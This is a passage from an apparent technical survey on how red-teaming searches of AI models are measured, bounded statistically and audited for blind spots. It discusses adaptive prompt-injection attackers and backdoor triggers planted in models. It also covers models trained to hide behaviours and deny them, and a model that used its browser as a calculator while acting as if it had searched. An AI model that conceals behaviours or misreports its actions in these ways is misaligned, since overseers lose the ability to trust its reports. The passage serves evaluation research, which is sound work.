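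*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tries to reward new strategies more directly, using a learned dictionary of attack strategies that is updated during training. Over five phases of training with this reward, a score for how well a fixed dictionary explained the attacks fell from 0.777 to 0.659. Without the reward, it rose from 0.797 to 0.860. With the reward, then, the attacks moved away from the strategies in the fixed dictionary, but this score is close to what the reward measures, so the attacker may have exploited it too.

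The same experiment also tested the models being trained to resist injections against a separate attack, ChatInject. The attack's success rate fell from 50% to 20% with the diversity reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. This is only modest evidence that the reward produced more useful attacks, because the run with the reward began with a weaker defender that had more room to improve, and the two runs finished close together.

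### Do varied roads produce varied driving?

Testers usually want varied tests because they expect varied behaviour from them. *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems* checked this with 53 measures of road diversity and more than 97,000 roads that two driving systems had driven in simulation. Some measures compare the shapes of two roads on a map, and others compare their sequences of bends. The published plan was to draw random sets of 10 to 100 roads and calculate how varied the roads and the driving were in each set. Twenty numbers would describe the driving on each road, including the car's average speed and how much its steering varied.

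Sets of more varied roads produced more varied driving. The correlation reached 0.95 for the best measure, Feature Map, which sorts roads into cells by properties such as smoothness and complexity, much as an archive does. This is good evidence for using a grid in this kind of test.

The correlation describes whole sets, and a varied set can still contain many roads on which the car does much the same thing. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes this redundancy as common in developers' road collections. Larger sets also tend to have both more varied roads and more varied driving, so the correlation can look stronger across sets of different sizes than among sets of equal size. Varied driving does not guarantee varied failures, since a car can drive in many ways without leaving its lane.

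The road result and the RL-Hammer result are compatible. In a lane-keeping test, the car responds mainly to the shape of the road, whereas an injection can contain a lot of text that doesn't affect the agent. The road study also drew its sets at random, so no search was trying to raise the diversity scores. A search rewarded for the area between two roads could probably raise its score by rotating one road on the map. BeamNG.AI would still drive the same bends, just as the agent in the RL-Hammer experiment received the same injection behind a new question. A measure based only on curvature would not reward the rotation.

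### Axes chosen by people and axes learned from behaviour

*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a review of these algorithms, calls the choice of axes crucial because it determines the shape of the whole collection. The main advantage of axes chosen by people is that a developer can understand the results and act on them. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with the attack's strategy and the way its text is encoded, so that defenders can group the findings and decide what to fix first. A label such as "role play" suggests which training examples to add, unlike a position on an unnamed learned axis.

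Designing a grid's axes by hand requires expertise, and the axes may miss important relationships, as *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out in a study of sound. Samvelyan and colleagues list Rainbow Teaming's fixed categories among its limitations and suggest discovering categories automatically.

*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) did this for robots. Its program, AURORA, compresses raw sensor data into a few numbers and uses them to measure how new a behaviour is. It performed about as well as programs with hand-coded axes and found behaviours that were new in more respects. A red-teamer could try the same with records of an agent's actions. In the office example, learned axes might separate the deleted file from the leaked data even if nobody had thought to list consequences.

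Learned axes can also separate behaviours that nobody needs to tell apart. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) notes that such methods usually maximise diversity without considering the task. An agent that opens the same files in a different order could fill a new cell without doing anything more harmful. If the program learns its axes from its own results, a type of failure it hasn't found cannot influence them.

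Coverage depends on whether the axes describe the prompt or the target's behaviour. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the grid with species, grouping attacks by the similarity of their text. Such a search could count a padded copy of an attack as a new species. If the axes describe what the agent did, adding an irrelevant question to the prompt gets no credit unless it changes the agent's actions. An attacker could still get credit for making the agent take harmless extra steps, so the axes should focus on actions with consequences.

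A tester can combine the approaches by using named categories for the main grid and a learned measure of behaviour to split its crowded cells. The tester can also revise the axes as results come in. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery* describes Interactive MAP-Elites, which lets users pick the most interesting axes before the search continues. In the office example, a tester who noticed that nine of the ten injections sent out private data could make the type of data an axis.

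## What can be guaranteed about failures that the search did not find?

A search will try only a tiny share of the inputs that the target could receive, no matter how a tester spreads it over categories. Without assumptions about the target, a finite set of passed tests guarantees nothing about untested inputs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves this with very simple programs. One kind returns 0 on every input except a single number m, on which it runs forever. For any finite set of tested inputs, some program of this kind has its m outside the set. Another kind counts down from a number d and then performs a forbidden action, so a tester who watches for a fixed time will miss the action if d is large enough.

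A chatbot could in principle behave the same way, failing only when a message contains one particular 20-character password. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses targets that misbehave only in a context that testers rarely sample. If each test has one chance in a million of hitting that context, testers need on the order of a million tests to tell a safe target from an unsafe one. Choosing each test in light of earlier replies doesn't help, because safe and unsafe targets reply alike until a test hits the context. Testers can avoid this limit by examining the model's internals. Many real targets are also easier to test than this worst case, because near-failures can guide the search.

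Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption, either about how the program draws its tests or about how the target responds to them.

### No failures in 3,000 draws

Suppose a program draws tests independently and the target fails on a share p of them. The chance that it passes N tests in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

If the true failure rate were above 0.0998%, fewer than 5% of 3,000-test runs would find no failures. A run that finds none therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

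Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red-teaming. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. A weaker guarantee takes fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the controllers of simulated robots, needs about 45 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5% with 90% confidence.

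The bound holds only if the judge catches the failures. If it catches only 80% of them, 3,000 clean verdicts put the true failure rate below about 0.125%. The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 300 templates with ten fills each, and the template alone decides whether the target fails. The tester then has only 300 independent draws, and the bound rises to about 1%.

Published results of zero often leave such details unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Google one allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's difficulty. These counts can't go straight into the formula, because 30 attempts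 at one task give information about that task but are not 30 draws from the range of possible tasks. A 0% reported without a count may also be a small number rounded down.

### Carrying the bound to other inputs

The bound covers tests drawn in the way the search draws them. Let P(x) be the chance that the search draws test x, and let Q(x) be its chance under another distribution, such as everyday use. If R is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), then

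Σ Q(x) ≤ R · Σ P(x),

where both sums run over the failing tests. The failure rate under Q is therefore at most R times the rate under P.

In the driving example, one of the 4,096 codes produces the clear, bright, empty road. If the tester cares equally about all 16 scenes, Q for that road is 1/16 and P is 1/4,096, so R is 256. After 3,000 clean draws, the bound of 0.0998% becomes about 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 77,000 clean draws, compared with 299 from an even encoding.

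The 26% figure is the worst case, in which all the remaining failure probability belongs to the test with the largest ratio. A tester who can count the codes for each scene can get a lower figure. Every scene except the empty road has at least seven codes, or 0.17% of the total, which is above 0.0998%. If each scene either always passes or always fails, the tester can rule out failures in those 15 scenes with 95% confidence, leaving at most one failing scene in 16, or 6.25%.

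The ratio R can easily make the bound useless. If half of real driving were on clear, bright, empty roads, R would be 2,048 and the bound would exceed 100%. If the encoding has no code for snow, P is zero for every snowy scene, and no number of failure-free draws gives a bound for driving in snow. With free text, nobody can calculate R, because that would require knowing how likely the attacker model is to write each possible prompt and how likely users are to write it.

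A developer can avoid the problem by drawing the tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They also audited about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's real traffic after its release for types of misbehaviour not on their list and found none. They concluded with 95% confidence that any new type occurred in fewer than 0.00286% of items, or about 1 in 35,000.

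That threshold depends on two assumptions registered in advance, that the audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new types. At a rate of 0.00286%, a type would appear about 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the chance of missing at least one of ten types is at most 5%. The evidence that the audit is this sensitive is thin, because it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour. A retrospective audit of simulated conversations detected calculator hacking, in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

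The simulation, which is the part available before release, can be far off. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even in a perfectly realistic simulation, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Ordinary conversations are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker will send.

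### Estimating the chance of a new failure class

Suppose 1,000 independent tests reveal several failure classes, eight of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new class is

(classes seen exactly once) / (number of tests) = 8/1,000 = 0.8%.

This is because a test picked at random from the 1,000 shows a failure class missing from the other 999 only if it is one of the eight tests whose class appeared once. The next test should have about the same chance of showing a new class.

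Ecologists use the Good-Turing method to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife they have yet to see. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. If a fuzzer finds no bugs, the tester can count other behaviours instead, such as the paths that inputs take through the program. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is then an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a bug, provided that every undiscovered bug would show up as a new behaviour. That condition is doubtful for AI agents, because harmful and harmless actions can use the same tool calls.

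The 0.8% is only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee for it. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N independent draws is no more than

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / N).

For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the margin is about 16 percentage points, so the guaranteed limit is nearly 17%. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 257,000 draws. The formula has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error will often be much smaller than the margin.

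The estimate also depends on how the tester defines the classes. The ten prompt injections filled eight cells when sorted by technique and location, but only three when sorted by the agent's action and the user's request. Six cells of the technique grid held exactly one injection, compared with one cell of the action grid. If the ten were independent draws from the successful attacks, the estimated chance that the next success would fill a new cell is 60% on the technique grid and 10% on the action grid.

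Even a good estimate gives only the combined probability of the unseen classes, not their number or severity. A total of 0.8% could be 80 classes with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, or 8,000 classes with a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 each. The estimate also leaves out everything the encoding cannot express. Böhme's example is a fuzzer that generates inputs only up to a certain size, testing a program with a bug that only larger inputs trigger. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore applies the estimate only to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

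### Searches that learn from earlier results

Good–Turing assumes that each class's chance of appearing stays the same throughout the search. Most red-teaming programs break this assumption because they use earlier results to choose later tests. Suppose a program uses 900 tests to rewrite one injection and then discovers a new technique. Of the eight classes it found exactly once, seven appeared in the last 100 of its 1,000 tests. The formula still gives a 0.8% chance that the next test will find a new class, but the recent results suggest that the chance is nearer 7%.

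The fuzzer AFL learns in a similar way. It keeps inputs that reached new parts of the program and edits them to make more. Böhme ran it on the image-processing program libjpeg-turbo and used the early results to predict how much of the code it would cover later. Eight of 11 predictions were within one percentage point. But ten minutes into the run, the predicted coverage for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual coverage was 83.3%, because AFL's edits had reached a new part of the program.

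Böhme found that such errors shrank as the fuzzer ran longer, since it made fewer discoveries that changed how it searched. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, however, finds that the standard estimators systematically understate the risk for fuzzers that learn, and that a tester who trusts them might need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The paper develops estimators for searches whose chances of discovery change over time.

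Another proposal is to wait until the number of program parts covered exactly once equals the number covered exactly twice, on the theory that the fuzzer has by then learned most of what it can. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this by comparing fuzzers that learn with fuzzers that don't, and by using artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code.

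Good–Turing can also overstate the risk when one test reveals many things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth test enters a long, rarely visited branch of a program. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so Good–Turing estimates a probability of 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one block seen exactly once. Three of the 100 tests do, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's, and it also did better with fuzzers that learn. A red-teamer could use the same correction when a single conversation makes an agent leak data, delete a file and send a payment.

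For a trained attacker, the simplest remedy is to stop training and draw a fresh sample from the final attacker. Both Good–Turing and the zero-failure bound then apply to that attacker. If each test builds on the one before, the tester can treat a whole run as one draw and start each run from scratch. If 20 runs find no failures, the zero-failure bound puts the chance that another run finds one below 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same figure for a check that produced no false alarms on 20 components, and notes that this figure gives no guarantee for kinds of component outside the sample.

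A few clean runs can still be strong evidence that a model is safe if the attacker would probably have broken an unsafe one. In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single clean run multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the procedure succeeded 85% of the time against a safe model, a clean run would multiply the odds by only 1.5. When the encoding cannot express a failure, the procedure's success rate is the same whether or not the model has that failure, so a clean run is no evidence about it.

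### Covering every combination of settings

A tester who chooses the tests directly can get a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance. Combinatorial testing starts from a list of factors, each with a few possible settings, and picks a small set of tests in which every pair of settings from different factors appears together at least once. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example with four factors and three settings each, where ten tests out of 81 possible combinations cover every pair. The reduction grows with the number of factors. For 20 yes-or-no features, eight tests out of more than a million combinations can cover every pair.

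If the target fails consistently and every failure depends on at most two of the listed factors, passing such a set proves there are no failures. The number of codes per test doesn't matter, because the tester isn't drawing at random.

Failures that depend on more factors can still escape. Each of these sets covers every pair of settings for rain, darkness, traffic and a pedestrian:

| Set A | Set B |
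|---|---|
| None of the four | All four |
| All except rain | Rain only |
| All except darkness | Darkness only |
| All except traffic | Traffic only |
| All except a pedestrian | A pedestrian only |

If the car fails only when all four features are absent, on the clear, bright, empty road, set A finds the failure and set B misses it. Covering every triple takes eight tests, but they can still miss this failure if the tester picks the eight scenes with an odd number of features, so only testing all 16 scenes guarantees finding it.

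*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies of real-world software in which combinations of two to four settings were enough to find more than 90% of failures. A neural network might well respond to more factors at once, and *TestifAI* (2026) describes the dependence on few factors as an assumption of the method. As *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains, the tester also has to divide continuous factors into a finite set of values, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens between those values.

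### Covering a range by distance

If the target's behaviour is known to change slowly as the input changes, a tester can rule out failures between tested values. Suppose a pedestrian crosses at between 1 and 3 metres per second, and the car's clearance changes by at most 4 metres for each 1 metre per second change in the pedestrian's speed. Twenty tests, spaced 0.1 metres per second apart, put every speed within 0.05 metres per second of a tested one. The clearance at an untested speed can then differ from the nearest result by at most 0.2 metres. If the car left more than 0.2 metres in all 20 tests, it will not hit the pedestrian at any speed in the range.

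Let L be the most the score can change per unit of distance between tests, and let r be the greatest distance from any possible test to the nearest one in the tested set. No possible test fails if every tested score is above the failure threshold by more than L × r. The distance has to be measured between the tests themselves rather than between their codes, because neighbouring tests can have very different codes.

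The number of tests needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of factors. With 20 intervals per factor, four factors take 160,000 tests, and the ten numbers that describe a five-segment road take about 10 trillion. The tester also needs to know L. An estimate from past tests could miss a sudden change, such as a camera that stops working in the heaviest rain.

### Why neither method works for free text

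A tester could treat each position in a prompt as a factor and each token as a setting. With 100,000 possible tokens, covering every pair of tokens in two positions takes at least 10 billion tests. Broader factors make the number manageable. For example, 34 techniques, six languages and three places to put the text give 612 combinations. But each combination covers a huge number of possible texts, and the target may fail on some and pass others, so one passed test per combination proves very little.

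Covering the space of prompts by distance gives a guarantee only if similar prompts get similar replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even paraphrases can get very different replies. They had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around the target model's safeguards. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19%. Tests would therefore have to be closer together than paraphrases of the same sentence to give a guarantee.

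### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A prompt that the target refuses can still show how close the target is to failing, because the same prompt may draw a harmful reply once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in samples much larger than the one they test. They convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then assume that the highest scores follow a straight line,

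ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extend the line to larger values of n.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore produce the failure about 1.7% of the time.

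Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (on a logarithmic scale), though 72% were within a factor of ten. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

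Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of that answer. A smaller experiment sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Its average error was a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for error when it is measured as a factor.

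The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, so a forecast based on one attacker's prompts is of little use for predicting the results of an attacker with a different encoding. Forecasting can still help a tester choose between attackers. Jones and colleagues used small samples to predict which of two attacker models would find the more dangerous prompt for the same cost. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

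Measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost by altering the target's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then giving each reply the weight

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

This matched estimates made from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples. It requires access to the model's weights. The altered model must also be able to produce every reply that the original can, for the same reason that the probability ratio has to be finite. Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts, but they split their rewordings at random, so the unseen prompts were mostly paraphrases of requests already in the sample.

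*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that methods like this deliberately cause many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. Extrapolation avoids that. Ordinary sampling often finds no failures and so gives an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method that gives fewer false zeros, and a way to score estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare risks without access to a model's internals. It covers 12 models, including two frontier ones, but measures excessive use of computing resources, not harmful replies.

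### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumptions | Effect of the encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Independent draws and a judge that catches every failure | The bound covers only the failure rate under the induced distribution |
| Probability-ratio bound | The same, plus a known limit on the ratio | Tests with few codes weaken the bound, and tests with no code remove it |
| Audit of real conversations | The audit notices any type seen ten times, and there are at most ten new types | Users supply the inputs, so the audit can miss failures that only an attacker would look for |
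| Good–Turing estimate | Independent draws from a distribution that stays the same | Unreachable classes don't count, and a search that learns can make the estimate too low |
| Combinatorial coverage | Consistent failures that depend on only a few listed factors | The number of codes doesn't matter, but the encoding must include the relevant factors |
| Distance-based covering | A known limit on how fast the target's score changes | Each added factor multiplies the number of tests |
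| Rare-failure forecast | Later prompts come from the same distribution, and the highest scores follow a straight line | A new encoding needs a new sample and a new forecast |

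## How can someone check a red-teaming search for blind spots?

Most of these guarantees cover only tests that the search can produce. An auditor can learn what a search leaves out by experimenting on the search itself, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

### Draw tests with the reward switched off

The auditor switches off the reward so that the program stops learning, draws about 1,000 codes and turns each one into a test. The auditor then sorts the tests into categories, and the share in each category estimates the induced distribution. If a category never appears in 1,000 independent draws, its share is probably below 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. The auditor should not use the encoding's own categories, because coverage of those would always look complete. If training changes the attacker, the auditor needs one sample from before training and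 one from after.

Checking for blind spots also means counting the codes that never become tests, because a report of only completed tests would hide them. On the benchmark IPI Arena, AutoPI's attacker model declined some of the goals, and Damianakis and Psounis report that it produced no usable injection in 24% of the sweep's attempts. Scenarios that AutoPI failed to break therefore got an average of 378 attempts instead of the planned 529. Slater and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker in audits of compliance with harmful requests. The provider flagged the attacker's calls as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them, except when the attacker had an outside codebase to work from.

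### Try to write known failures in the encoding

Next, the auditor collects known failures from incident reports and human testers and tries to write each one as a code. Some will fit, some will fit only in a changed form, and some will not fit at all. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, which sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Human testers discovered this by talking to the model, and a search that can only send text could not have found it.

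This check works best with failures that the designers had not seen when they built the encoding, such as those reported later. An encoding based on known attacks will be able to express those attacks.

A model that writes tests freely can in principle produce almost any text. The auditor can still compare each known failure with the search's fixed limits, such as its languages, message length and number of turns, and then look for the same technique among the 1,000 sampled tests. Sending the known attack directly to the target also helps. If the target fails but the judge reports a pass, the judge missed the failure, and a better encoding of the tests would not have fixed that.

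If 11 of 50 known failures do not fit the encoding, the encoding may exclude more or less than 22% of all failures, because the 50 are only the ones that people happened to find and report. The list of those 11 is more useful than the percentage, because the developer can use it to see what to add.

### Measure how far one edit moves the test

The auditor then takes a few hundred codes, applies one of the search's own edits to each, and compares the tests before and after. Very small changes suggest that the search will stay close to its starting examples, while very large changes suggest that it cannot build on a near-failure. Running the target on both versions of each test shows whether the target's behaviour also changes.

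A more direct check is to start the search a few edits away from a known failure and see whether it finds the failure again. If it does so from one edit away but not from five, it will probably find that failure only when it happens to start nearby.

### Plant failures and count how many the search recovers

An auditor can also train a copy of the target to misbehave in chosen ways and check what share of these failures the search finds. That share directly measures the search's performance, provided that the people running the search do not know what to look for.

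*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organisers trained language models to produce 100 harmful outputs, each in response to any of ten secret triggers. Contestants had the models' weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

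One score measured how closely the model's output matched the planted output when given a contestant's string. The winning team, using a version of GCG, scored 0.987 out of 1. The other score measured how much the strings resembled the planted triggers, and the same team scored 0.167. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers scored between 0.14 and 0.17 because they happened to share some words with the real ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that most of the recovered triggers did not match the originals.

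The winning search could therefore make the model misbehave almost every time without finding the planted triggers. A developer who blocked only the strings it found would have left the planted triggers working. An auditor should decide beforehand whether recovery means finding the harmful output or the planted trigger.

The challenge also shows that a score can lead a search away from a planted failure. Maloyan and colleagues found that small changes to the planted triggers often produced strings that scored better, so a search could leave the right answer even if it started there.

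### Recovery rates in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours instead of secret strings. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and another model checked whether any of them described the hidden behaviour.

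| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Records of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

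The investigator could also use the first three methods without a helper model, but it then succeeded no more often than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. So the investigator could write prompts of these kinds, but it wrote too few of them, or poor ones. An audit that checked only what an encoding can express would not reveal this problem.

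The Petri result shows that a list of starting scenarios can change which failures an investigator finds. The investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri records, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the records, compared with 60 with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Petri's default scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage. The records also distracted the investigator, which questioned the target about a third as often after reading them.

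Some misses happened after the search had found the evidence. One model became more and more excited during a conversation, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Recovery rates therefore measure the whole process, including how well the investigator interprets the results.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

The recovery rate depends heavily on how the model learned the failure. In AuditBench, tools averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new tool that raised recovery to 83–91%, but only for models trained on documents.

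In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, using seven training methods for each habit. To isolate the effect of the training method, they adjusted the training so that all the versions showed the habit about equally often. Tools that read the models' internal activations still detected the habit much more easily in some versions than in others. Mixing the habit into a model's original training often made it harder to detect, and training a second model on the outputs of a model that had the habit usually made it much harder.

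These experiments used models with about a billion parameters and tools that inspect their internals, so the differences may be smaller or larger for a search that only sends prompts. The results still give reason to doubt that the recovery rate for one set of planted failures applies to natural ones. Natural failures could be harder to find, because the narrow training used to plant failures leaves obvious traces, or easier, because models usually haven't been trained to avoid admitting them.

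An auditor can limit the problem by planting failures in several ways and reporting the rate for each method separately. Writing the behaviour into the target's instructions is the easiest method, but the behaviour then tends to appear in unrelated conversations too. Szablewski and colleagues found it in up to 12.5% of unrelated conversations with models instructed this way, compared with at most 1% for models they trained directly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also recommends checking that the altered model remains about as capable as the original. If it has become generally worse, the search might find that damage instead of the planted behaviour.

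It also helps to plant some failures that appear only in tests the encoding rarely produces. If the search finds only the planted failures near its common tests, its average recovery rate will overstate how well it finds the rare ones.

### Run a second search and compare the findings

Planted failures test a search on problems that somebody thought of. Running a differently built search on the real target gives a rough estimate of how many failure classes both have missed. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ classes and share m of them, the estimated total is

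N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The second search found m of the first search's n₁ classes, a share of m/n₁. If it found the same share of all classes, the total is n₂, the number of classes it found, divided by that share. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

AutoPI's sweep succeeded with 31 techniques and its three rivals together with 28, of which 25 were the same. The estimate is 31 × 28 / 25, or 34.7. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, designed for small counts, also gives 34.7:

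N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Damianakis and Psounis had their labellers choose from a list of exactly 34 techniques. The attackers together used all 34, so the estimate suggests that they missed at most one. But if an injection had used a 35th technique, the labellers could only have given it one of the existing labels or none. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the attackers covered the list, but it can't show whether the list is complete.

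An open list of findings leaves room for unexpected ones. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 20 penetration testers, who look for security weaknesses by attacking a system, worked with a language model and 20 worked without one. The group with the model reported 104 distinct findings and the other group reported 62. The groups had 46 findings in common, so together they reported 120. The overlap formula gives an estimate of about 140 in total, including findings both groups missed.

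### Why the overlap estimate is usually too low

Suppose a system has 100 failure classes, and 40 of them appear only in languages that neither search can generate. Each search independently finds half of the other 60, so they find 30 each, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, which leaves out all 40 classes in the shared blind spot.

The estimate also drops when some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose 30 of the 60 reachable classes are easy, and each search finds 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each still finds 30 classes on average, but they now share about 25, and the estimate falls to about 37. This probably happened with the penetration testers, since both groups would tend to notice the obvious weaknesses. Conversely, two searches that specialise in different techniques will share few findings, which makes the estimate too high.

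Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested overlap estimates on a problem where the true total was known. Several logs recorded what AI agents did, and each log missed some actions. When an estimate used two logs that failed during the same outages, its 95% interval contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs. When the estimate also used a different kind of record, the changes that the agents had left behind, the interval contained the true total in 269 runs.

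That estimate also depended on its assumptions. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record could not capture. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. An auditor cannot tell from the estimate whether two searches share a blind spot, and can only judge by looking at how the searches were built.

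A second search with the same attacker model, starting examples and judge is of little use for finding the first search's blind spots, even if its templates are different. Pairing an automated English-language search with people who test in other languages would be better.

The auditor also has to decide when two findings are the same. Theodoro's estimates became less reliable when the program matched log entries by the action's effect, because different actions can have the same effect. In red-teaming, sorting findings into broad classes lowers the estimate because different failures get counted as matches. Very narrow classes raise it by hiding real matches.

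### Compare equal numbers of successes

To compare the variety of two searches, the auditor should use equal numbers of successes, as Damianakis and Psounis did for AutoPI and its rivals. Suppose a search has n successes, and n_c of them use technique c. The average number of techniques in a random sample of k successes is

Σ [1 − C(n − n_c, k) / C(n, k)],

where the sum covers all techniques and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a technique appears in four of 400 successes, a sample of 100 includes it about 69% of the time, so it adds 0.69 to the average.

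As in that comparison, the labellers should not know which search produced a text, and the auditor should check their accuracy. Damianakis and Psounis compared their model's labels with a reference set in which one of the two researchers had settled the disputed cases. For sub-techniques, 89% of the labels from a single model call were correct, and a single call found 87% of the labels in the reference set.

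Every search also needs several runs. When it could only chat with the model, AuditBench's investigator identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, it would need 11 runs for an even chance of finding the bias. Erdem recommends that logs of repeated runs record outages at the company hosting the model separately from the model's own refusals and failures. An early draft of Erdem's study had mixed them up.

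### What outsiders need from a developer

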